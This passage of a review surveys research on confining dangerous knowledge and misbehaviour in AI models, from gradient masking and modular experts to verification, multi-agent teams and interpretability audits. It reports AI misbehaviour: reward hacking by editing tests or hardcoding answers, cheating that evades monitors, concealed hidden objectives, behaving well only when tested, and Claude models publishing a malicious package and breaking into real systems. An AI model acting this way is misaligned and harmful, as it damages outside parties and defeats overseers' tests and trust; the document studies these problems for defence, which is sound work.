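Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and treated biology, about 4% of the text, as the dangerous subject. The labels came from Wikipedia's automatic classifier. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology.

The obvious alternative is data filtering, in which developers delete the dangerous text before training. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. A strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, since articles on those subjects contain a good deal of biology. To compare the results, Shilov and colleagues worked out how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss:

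| Subject of the test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% less | 95–96% less | 99% less |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% less | 67% less | 38% less |
| Culture, geography, history | 10% more | 15% more | 5% less |

Selective Gradient Masking removed slightly more knowledge of biology than the strict filter did and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The filtered models did better on culture and history because the computation saved by leaving out biology was used to train them on more text of other kinds. The masked model did slightly worse on those subjects, as if it had received about 5% less training.

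The knowledge was also slow to return after masking. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on biology until it matched an ordinary model, which took 350 steps after masking, 350 after strict filtering and 325 after weak filtering. It took only 50 steps after representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a common method that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous text. RMU apparently hides much of the knowledge instead of removing it.

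With these settings, the complete model was poor at biology even before the deletion, and an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less computation. This is a problem for a developer who hopes to offer the complete model to trusted biologists and the reduced one to everyone else. Looser masks lowered the figure to 30%, but the deletion then removed less. Shilov and colleagues measured loss in a small model and did not test dangerous abilities directly. They also expect that a user could still put the missing information into the prompt.

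### What happens to unlabelled examples

If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole network learns from it. Gradient routing can limit the damage through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. The update to a neuron's output weight is proportional to the neuron's activation. If a removable neuron has an activation of 2.0 on an unlabelled virology passage and a general neuron has 0.2, the removable neuron's output weight changes ten times as much. Once the removable part predicts such passages well, the error is small, so the general part has little left to learn from them.

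Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a different model, a 64-million-parameter one they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they gave the trained model Spanish text without labels or masks, the updates went mainly to the reserved part. In a separate run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled during training. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen fewer than a million tokens of it. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

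Spanish is an easy case, because most of its words do not occur in English stories. The unlabelled documents were also chosen at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss documents that look unusual. But absorption seems to extend to related ideas. Cloud and colleagues directed the updates for a single token, "California", to one dimension of the residual stream. Afterwards, the other tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

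Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put several removable modules into one model. Their main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer can switch on any of 16 combinations, so a vaccine laboratory could use the virology module without the cybersecurity one. Training took about as much computation as training one ordinary model. Filtering the training data requires a new training run for every combination, and took five times as much computation for the five combinations that Roland and colleagues compared.

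Deleting the modules removed knowledge about as well as filtering did when the labels were complete. With half of the labels missing, deletion worked much better than filtering. The model then predicted the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Even 60% is a lot, though a model can learn much of what it needs to predict a specialised paper from general text alone. In further tests with complete labels and models of up to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost more of the forbidden knowledge. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would later blur the separation.

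### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods work while a model is first learning, so they are of little use to a company that already has one. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move the knowledge afterwards. Their method, REX, starts from a finished mixture of experts. In each layer it finds the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in comparison with general text, adds a copy of each, and weakens the originals. It then trains the model further on both kinds of text under two masking rules:

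- Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the original ones. (Both also train the router.)
- On general text, the router cannot choose the new experts, because REX sets their scores to minus infinity before the router makes its selection.

The gradient rule keeps the original experts from learning more hazardous knowledge. The routing rule makes them handle general text on their own, and the hazardous knowledge they still hold should fade because nothing reinforces it. Extra penalties push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies RMU to the rest of the model.

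Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models with biology and cybersecurity as the hazards. The biology results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B show what each step contributes. The hazard test is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and the general test covers school and university subjects:

| Version of the model | Hazard test | General test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
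| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| Deleted and RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Deleted and RMU, experts restored for fine-tuning, then deleted again | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deleting the experts lowered the hazard score by only 20 points, so most of the knowledge was still in the rest of the model. RMU alone lowered the score more, but its effect almost vanished after Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. REX held up much better when they restored the new experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, presumably because those experts took up most of the hazardous learning.

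Only the developer has the deleted experts, so someone who downloads the public model would have to fine-tune it without them. The closest test of this is the row that ends at 63.0%. Since the fine-tuning data contained little or no biology, most of the rise probably came from knowledge that was already in the remaining weights. Fine-tuning on biology papers might recover more.

The general score fell by 5.2 points. More than half of the drop came from ten biology and health subjects that make up only 15% of the questions. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a doctor and a weapon maker need many of the same facts.

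### Why a disposition is harder to confine

In all of these experiments, researchers had identified the danger in advance and labelled at least some examples of it. Absorption can also capture unlabelled examples related to a known danger, but a developer has to suspect the danger before setting a module aside for it, and emergent misbehaviour is by definition something that developers did not predict.

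Developers can predict some broad types of misbehaviour, such as dishonesty, and could reserve a module for that. But dishonesty, unlike knowledge of virology, is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way. It has no subject matter of its own, since a model uses the same knowledge of a test result to lie about it as to report it honestly. Dishonesty is also harder to label, because the lies that go unlabelled will tend to be the ones that fooled the labeller. A model without its virology module simply fails at virology, but one without its dishonesty module still has to answer the question, so some other part must have learned to answer it honestly.

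Cloud and colleagues ran a small reinforcement-learning experiment in which an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares. The game ended when the agent reached either of two squares, one marked with a diamond and the other with a ghost. The researchers wanted it to go to the diamond, but they could check which square it had reached only some of the time, and the agent could see when they would be able to check. When they penalised the agent each time they caught it at the ghost, it learned a simple form of deception, avoiding the ghost under supervision but otherwise going to it when it was nearby.

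They then gave the agent two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs. When they could see where a game had ended, they updated only the expert for that square and trained the gate to select it. In unsupervised games, they updated the whole network. Afterwards they used the diamond expert alone, and it headed for the diamond even in games whose endings they couldn't see. With 5% of squares supervised, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision.

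This shows that routing can separate two behaviours even when labels are scarce and the agent can tell when it is being watched. But the agent had only two places to go, and each had its own expert. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not behave sensibly after part of it is deleted.

### Confining the habit of cheating

Reward hacking is a more realistic test. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B number puzzles to solve in code. The model returned both its solution and the test for it, and earned the reward if the solution passed the test, so it could cheat by changing the test. An automatic monitor detected one kind of cheating and missed the rest.

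When Ward and colleagues penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to a kind of cheating that the monitor missed, which it used on about 26% of attempts. For their own method, GRAFT, they froze the original model and added two sets of neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete after training. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the removable set, and all others updated both. The monitor never affected the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it. The model cheated on 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning, up to 38% during it, and 1.6% after the removable set was deleted. It had also become better at the puzzles.

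Absorption may have had little to do with this result. The model had already found an easy way to cheat that the monitor recognised, so the undetected kinds never became common in training. In some of the team's smaller experiments, the undetected kinds did occur throughout training, and the deletion still suppressed them. One experiment rewarded a model with 135 million parameters for adding words such as "actually" and "indeed" to its answers, using a monitor that did not detect "indeed". A penalty taught the model to say "indeed" consistently, which GRAFT largely avoided.

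The removable neurons also seem to have held something broader than one trick. Ward and colleagues gave the puzzle-trained model ordinary programming problems in a similar format. Before the deletion, it cheated on about 40% of them, mostly by writing the expected answers into its program, which it had not done in training. The original model cheated on 11.5%, and the model after deletion on 9.9%. The coding agent described at the beginning cheated in the same way, and here a label for a different form of cheating was enough to confine this one to the removable neurons. The transfer was fragile, though, as the extra cheating appeared in only one of five variations on the prompt format.

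They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models' work on coding tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and they labelled a fifth of the cheating records. When they told the fine-tuned model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, whereas the original model cheated on about 30%. The same set-up without routing cheated on about 80%, so the masks evidently prevented the cheating. Without the instruction to cheat, most of the methods they compared led to cheating on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. They ran each method only once.

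GRAFT can fail in two ways. If a model starts cheating on every attempt, it produces no honest solutions for the neurons that will be kept to learn from. If what the removable neurons learn from detected cheating does not carry over to undetected kinds, the model will still cheat in those ways after the removable neurons are gone. Ward and colleagues used monitors with simple blind spots, and the errors of a language model monitor may be harder to contain.

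Because the original weights are frozen, the method confines only what a model learns during the new training and leaves earlier behaviour in place. On the programming problems, deleting the module returned cheating to roughly its original rate, not to zero. If the persona account is right and networks learn bad characters during pretraining, this seriously limits the method's use against dishonesty. A developer would then have to route novels, forum arguments and reports of fraud into the removable module during pretraining. Deleting that module could leave a model unable to recognise a liar, much as Nadaf's treatment may have removed a model's ability to represent any bad character.

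## Is a system safe if each of its parts can be understood?

Developers can also divide the work among separate systems, instead of reserving parts of one network for particular knowledge or habits. They could replace the coding agent with one component that writes the program and another that writes and runs the tests. If the component that writes the program can't open the test files, it can't edit them or copy the expected answers, whatever goes on inside its network. Each component also has a smaller job, which should make it easier to check, and people can read whatever passes between the two.

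### Building from narrow components

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could become fully general without any single agent that does everything. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, broad abilities come from many components with bounded tasks, such as translating a text or predicting whether people would approve of a plan. Some of the services develop new services.

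This arrangement gives people several ways to control a system. They can withhold information from a component, which then can't pass it on. They can have components compete or criticise each other's proposals. They can also monitor which services the system calls. A system that organises food production can be expected to call services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins should trigger an alarm.

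Drexler thought it unwise to assume that deep learning would become transparent, so his design makes the system's organisation visible but lets its parts remain opaque. He expected "unintended, perverse interactions" between services to be routine, but thought developers would learn from experience which arrangements cause them. He thought this would be easier than controlling one self-improving agent.

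Four years later, Drexler revisited *Reframing Superintelligence* and judged that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. Companies now build systems out of many cooperating agents, but these are often copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions. Each copy could do almost any of the others' jobs, so the system divides labour as Drexler described but lacks the narrow components that were supposed to make it safer by limiting what each part could do.

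The proposal in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) is stricter, because the components must also work in ways that people understand. Conjecture, an AI company, wants a chess AI to play well for the same reasons that strong human players do. It calls any computation that nobody understands "Magic". It accepts that useful systems will need some, but wants developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it is. The programming language Rust similarly requires programmers to mark code as unsafe if it lacks the language's usual memory protections. Conjecture also wants the finished system to stay within roughly human abilities, because society has long experience of managing those.

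A reader of Conjecture's proposal objected that society does not manage corporations very well, citing those whose leaders race to build dangerous AI. Conjecture concedes that its route to advanced AI is slower. It draws a comparison with chess, where AlphaZero, which taught itself to play, is stronger and in a sense simpler than Deep Blue, which needed a great deal of specialised human work. This is close to Sutton's argument against building human knowledge into AI systems.

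Conjecture withheld most technical details because it did not want to help competitors, so outsiders had little to test. In 2026 its website still promoted the approach as a way to automate real workflows with components that use language models sparingly. The approach may well produce more reliable office software, but that does not show that such a system can match the leading models.

### Proving that the whole is safe

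Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to prove something about a system's effects, whether or not anyone can read the AI inside it. Their framework has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

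If an AI proposed new drugs, for example, the specification could limit how harmful a molecule may be. The world model would predict what a proposed molecule does in the body, and the verifier would check the prediction against the limit. People have to trust the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like it to be readable, which places the legible part outside the neural network.

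An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can allow for its own errors. Suppose the verifier has proved that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then

probability that the plan is safe in reality ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. An agent that works for days would need an extremely accurate model.

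They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous AI needs to accurately model only the plan it has chosen, whereas a verifier needs to model everything the AI might do. The verifier could reject any plan that it cannot model well, but the AI would then be less useful.

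Writing the specification may be just as hard. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it and what happens next.

Dalrymple directed a £59 million programme to develop these ideas at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped funding for a planned machine-learning team because leading AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the agency then dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical systems, such as power grids. Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on tools that let AI agents write software and prove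 it correct, and on uses in cybersecurity. Dalrymple is now an adviser, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director.

The new aim is more modest than a guarantee about an AI's effects on the world, but it would help with the coding agent. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is much harder for an agent to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A program that contains only the answers the tests expect would fail. But the proof covers only what the specification mentions.

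### Accidents without a faulty part

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because of the way its leg sensors and engine software interacted. The software was supposed to switch off the engines when the sensors detected touchdown. But the sensors could also give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. Investigators concluded that the software had most likely stored this signal, treated it as a touchdown and stopped the engines about 40 metres up.

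Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the case to show that an accident can happen without any component failing. The legs and sensors behaved as engineers knew they might. The software met its written requirements, which did not mention the false signal, so a proof that the code met them would have succeeded. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework could have caught the fault only if somebody had included the false signal in the world model.

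Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that engineers should treat it as a control problem. In her method, engineers start with the accidents they want to prevent, such as shutting off the engines too early, and then work out which part of the system has to prevent each one and what information that part needs.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are practically inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee and in which trouble spreads faster than anyone can respond. His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only the command sent to the valve. Misled by this and other readings, the operators cut back the emergency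 cooling water.

Here, unlike on the lander, a part did break. But the plant could have survived a stuck valve if the operators had known about it, and the light was working as designed. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices add interactions and can make a system harder to understand. If he is right, some systems are too dangerous to build. Leveson thinks engineers can often prevent such accidents by changing how the parts control one another. The dispute resembles the one over whether misbehaviour can be designed out of neural networks, and experiments on teams of AI agents now provide some evidence on it.

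### The same agents, grouped differently

Someone can understand every part of a system, and how the parts connect, without understanding the whole. For example, an engineer may know exactly how a transistor works, how transistors make up a processor, and how a program trains a neural network on that processor, yet have little idea what the trained network has learned.

People can still build an understandable system out of understandable parts. Programmers can maintain operating systems with tens of millions of lines of code because they designed the connections between the parts as carefully as the parts. But the connections get harder to design as the number of parts grows, so most of the work would remain after dividing a network into a million readable pieces.

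*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) includes a test of how much the arrangement of parts matters. The researchers formed groups of nine agents, and each group could complete up to eight jobs, depending on how its agents spread their requests between the available options. They added a number to each agent's prompt. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other each saw a different one. Across all the groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts, so only the grouping differed.

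Groups of agents running the model Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when the agents saw the same number and 7.25 when they saw different numbers. For Gemini, the averages were 5.50 and 7.25. Yet overall, agents chose the main option almost equally often in both conditions, in 160 and 158 of 216 requests for Sol. Presumably, agents that saw the same number tended to make the same choice and interfered with each other. Even someone who knew how an agent responds to each of these prompts could not have predicted a group's result without knowing which agents were grouped together.

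### Teams that are less careful than their members

Similarly, agents that mean well can still do harm together if none of them sees the combined effect of their actions. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically than single agents, even though developers had trained the underlying models to behave well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

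In the main experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14.

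Srinivasan and colleagues tested five models in two arrangements, typically running each arrangement about 30 times. In one, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager divided the job among eight coders, who could not message each other. All nine agents in a run were copies of the same Claude model.

The teams' programs generally missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The share caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, and only about one point lower with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or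 even from tests of the same team on a different task.

To find the cause, the researchers had another model check the records of every run for whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them. The coders tended to stay within their own assignments. When they did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, the term psychologists use when bystanders each expect someone else to help.

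They then tried various changes to the team and estimated how much of each improvement these three behaviours could explain:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
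| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the complete program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It hardly affected how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. This would explain why the lead and the document worked best together.

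The group chat's gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap on the sepsis task, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not close it either. Assigning responsibility apparently helped much more when only one agent had it than when all of them did.

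The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The model that read the records was given the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models, and Opus 4.6 teams with both the lead and the document were still 8 points behind. Across ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead more than closed the gap for Opus 4.1. All the models came from Anthropic.

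What counts as safe here is also open to question. Catching more cases meant treating more people and spending more money, so the teams were partly choosing a different trade-off between catching cases and limiting treatment and spending. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's choice as the standard, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal but would be more debatable elsewhere.

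The study shows that a model's good behaviour when working alone did not determine how a team of copies would behave. This supports Leveson and Perrow against anyone who hopes to certify a system one part at a time. The study does not test readable components in the sense of a sparse or concept-based model, because nobody examined the agents' networks. The remedy supports Leveson more than Perrow. The researchers removed much of the fault by giving one agent a view of the whole and the authority to act on it, without changing any weights. They could find this remedy because the agents' messages and actions were readable, even though their internal computations were not.

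### When each agent works for someone else

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents at least shared a task. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent its own user and had them compete for something they all needed. They compared this with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. Across 77 scenarios in four environments, the separate agents did worse as a group in every environment. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them, with agents that could message each other:

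| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for running AI jobs overnight | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code changes | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

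In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator respected a particular user's request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes differed between environments. In the contest for the overnight budget, many agents in large groups did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. At the clinic, the agents often had the necessary information but failed to use it. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 agents missed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. Opus 5 agents also did better there when they could not message each other, so more communication did not reliably help.

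The group orders failed because the agent that placed the order often hadn't read the user's request. The request had almost always been sent to that agent, which read it before ordering only about half to two-thirds of the time. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, 45.5% respected the request without any change. Adding a team lead barely raised that share, to 47.4%, while a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%.

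A coordinator did help with the overnight budget, where no agent had been setting priorities, but teams of four and eight agents outperformed the coordinator when told to rank jobs by value. At the clinic, giving every agent better instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. So no arrangement seems to work everywhere, and researchers had to find out how each group was failing before they could choose a remedy.

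Somebody also has to be able to apply it. One company can appoint a safety lead for its own team of agents. But agents that belong to different people may meet in a shared code repository or a group order that none of their developers designed, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that such groups may have neither a lead nor common instructions. The platform where the agents meet could still impose rules, like the block on checkout. Otherwise, developers would have to train each agent to consider people it does not work for.

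## Has looking inside trained models explained real misbehaviour?

Most models now in use were not designed to be readable. When one misbehaves, investigators can study its outputs and actions, or use post hoc interpretability to look for an explanation inside the finished network. Looking inside might detect misbehaviour that isn't visible in the outputs, explain what caused it, or show developers how to prevent it, but a method that does one of these may not do the others.

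### A fault hidden on purpose

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that tested whether investigators could find a fault deliberately hidden in a model. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning and are meant to predict what people will like. One of these errors was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit the errors and to conceal this. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, even at the user's expense.

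Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that outsiders can find a concealed objective if they have enough access, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the winning teams had the training data as well as the weights. The two work well together, since a team could see which features were active during an odd answer and then look up the training documents that activated the same features. But searching the documents alone might have been enough to find the objective, because they openly described the reward model's errors.

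The teams also knew there was something to find. People auditing an ordinary model don't know whether it has a fault, and its training data may contain no document that describes one. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a version of the model that anyone can use to compare auditing methods.

### When a simpler method works better

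Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then tested them on practical tasks, including the detection of harmful requests. The rival method was a linear probe, a very small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. It computes

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The team compared this with a probe that could use only a few of an autoencoder's features instead of the whole of h.

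Ordinary probes generally coped better with unfamiliar prompts than probes that use autoencoder features. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a feature that represents harmful intent should respond to a threat however someone words it, while an ordinary probe might learn superficial details of its training examples. One likely reason for the result is that an autoencoder loses part of the activation vector, which an ordinary probe can still use. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models.

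In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) express some regret about this work. For months they judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features, although nobody knew how small the error had to be for the method to be useful. They found out much faster by testing it on practical tasks. The team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as whether a model represents a person as someone it knows facts about. Once researchers know what they are looking for, it is usually better to collect examples of it and train a probe.

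This makes the negative results less damaging for emergent misbehaviour than they first appear. A probe needs labelled examples, and people can't label a fault they haven't thought of. An autoencoder finds candidate features without labels, but someone still has to recognise which of them indicates a fault.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

In that December 2025 post, the DeepMind team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team calls this pragmatic interpretability.

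Nanda and colleagues give several reasons. Progress towards complete explanations had disappointed them, and the error in sparse autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing. Networks often compensate when researchers switch off one part. Most methods struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools in complicated environments, which is where the most important behaviour now occurs. But current models misbehave in more interesting ways than their predecessors, so researchers have real cases on which to test their methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking.

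In the post, the team is also pessimistic about interpretable design. They acknowledge progress on networks built to be readable but see no sign that these will become cheap enough for the most capable models. They wrote this before Guide Labs released Steerling-8B and Cammarata retrained an image classifier to be readable, though neither model is close to the frontier.

Their main example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The team got this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders produced nothing better.

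Here internal access revealed misbehaviour that ordinary testing had missed, but it did not explain why the model misbehaved or fix the misbehaviour. The 8% figure also warrants some caution, because subtracting a direction can have side effects. Nanda and colleagues consider it a central difficulty to show that a model is behaving as it would outside a test, and not merely reacting to the intervention.

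Some researchers think the change of direction gives up too much. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and that demanding results within ten years discourages this kind of science. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The objection is reasonable if safety requires a complete theory of how networks work. But the team does not ask everyone to abandon that goal, and users have little reason to believe a method's explanations if it has never helped with a practical task.

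### A wrong answer explained

Researchers have had more success with small, repeatable faults. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The model picked wrong options rather than refusing to answer.

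They traced this to attention, where a head copies most from the tokens whose keys best match its query. When the harmful statement was present, a refusal feature in the query and harm-detection features in the key together weakened the match with the correct answer, so the heads that normally look up the answer attended to it less. When the researchers subtracted the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

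A score of 48.1% is roughly what guessing between two options would give. A model that deliberately misled dangerous users every time would have scored close to 0%. A failure to look up the answer therefore explains the result better than consistent lying does, though the average could reflect a mixture of the two. Someone who saw only the answers might easily have assumed the model was being deceptive.

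In this case the researchers explained the behaviour and could reverse it, which is the standard an explanation of real misbehaviour should ideally meet. But Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and the behaviour consists of choosing one letter, whereas the misbehaviour that worries developers most can extend over hundreds of actions.

### Turning activations into sentences

For longer behaviour, Anthropic has increasingly used a method that describes activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first turns an activation vector h into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector:

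h → description → ĥ

Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the original h. Leaving something important out of a description should make the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model seemed to represent that it was being tested but did not say so.

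Nothing in the training directly rewards a true description. If an invented detail doesn't affect the second copy's output, training doesn't penalise it, so a fluent description can mix facts about the activations with fiction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. They also ran an automated version of the auditing game, in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with these descriptions did better than agents with the alternative tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data. This is better evidence for the value of internal access than the original game, where the winning teams had both the data and the weights, although researchers had planted the fault in both games.

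### Claude models attack real systems

The 2026 incidents were a harder test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns seven runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each run was supposed to be an exercise in retrieving a secret from a simulated network. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open.

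In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In other runs, an internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made the exercise impossible, tried several times to abandon it, and then broke into someone else's machine.

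In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The models often wrote this in their reasoning. In September, the company withdrew the explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own account of their beliefs.

Much of the evidence for the change came from behavioural experiments. The investigators showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence it had received during the incident, without the rest of the record, and it judged 79% of the pieces to be from real systems. During the incident, its reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but something in the longer context biased how it interpreted them.

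They also returned to particular moments, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue. The results differed considerably between the three models they studied in depth:

| Model | Effect of evidence that the target was real | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Changed what the model said, but not clearly what it did | A flat statement that the target was on the public internet |
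| Internal research model | 5.5% of replays backed down, compared with 0% when the target looked fictional | A statement, inserted into its reasoning, that the situation was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Almost none: 67% of replays acted against the target, compared with 69% | A note from the operator prohibiting access |

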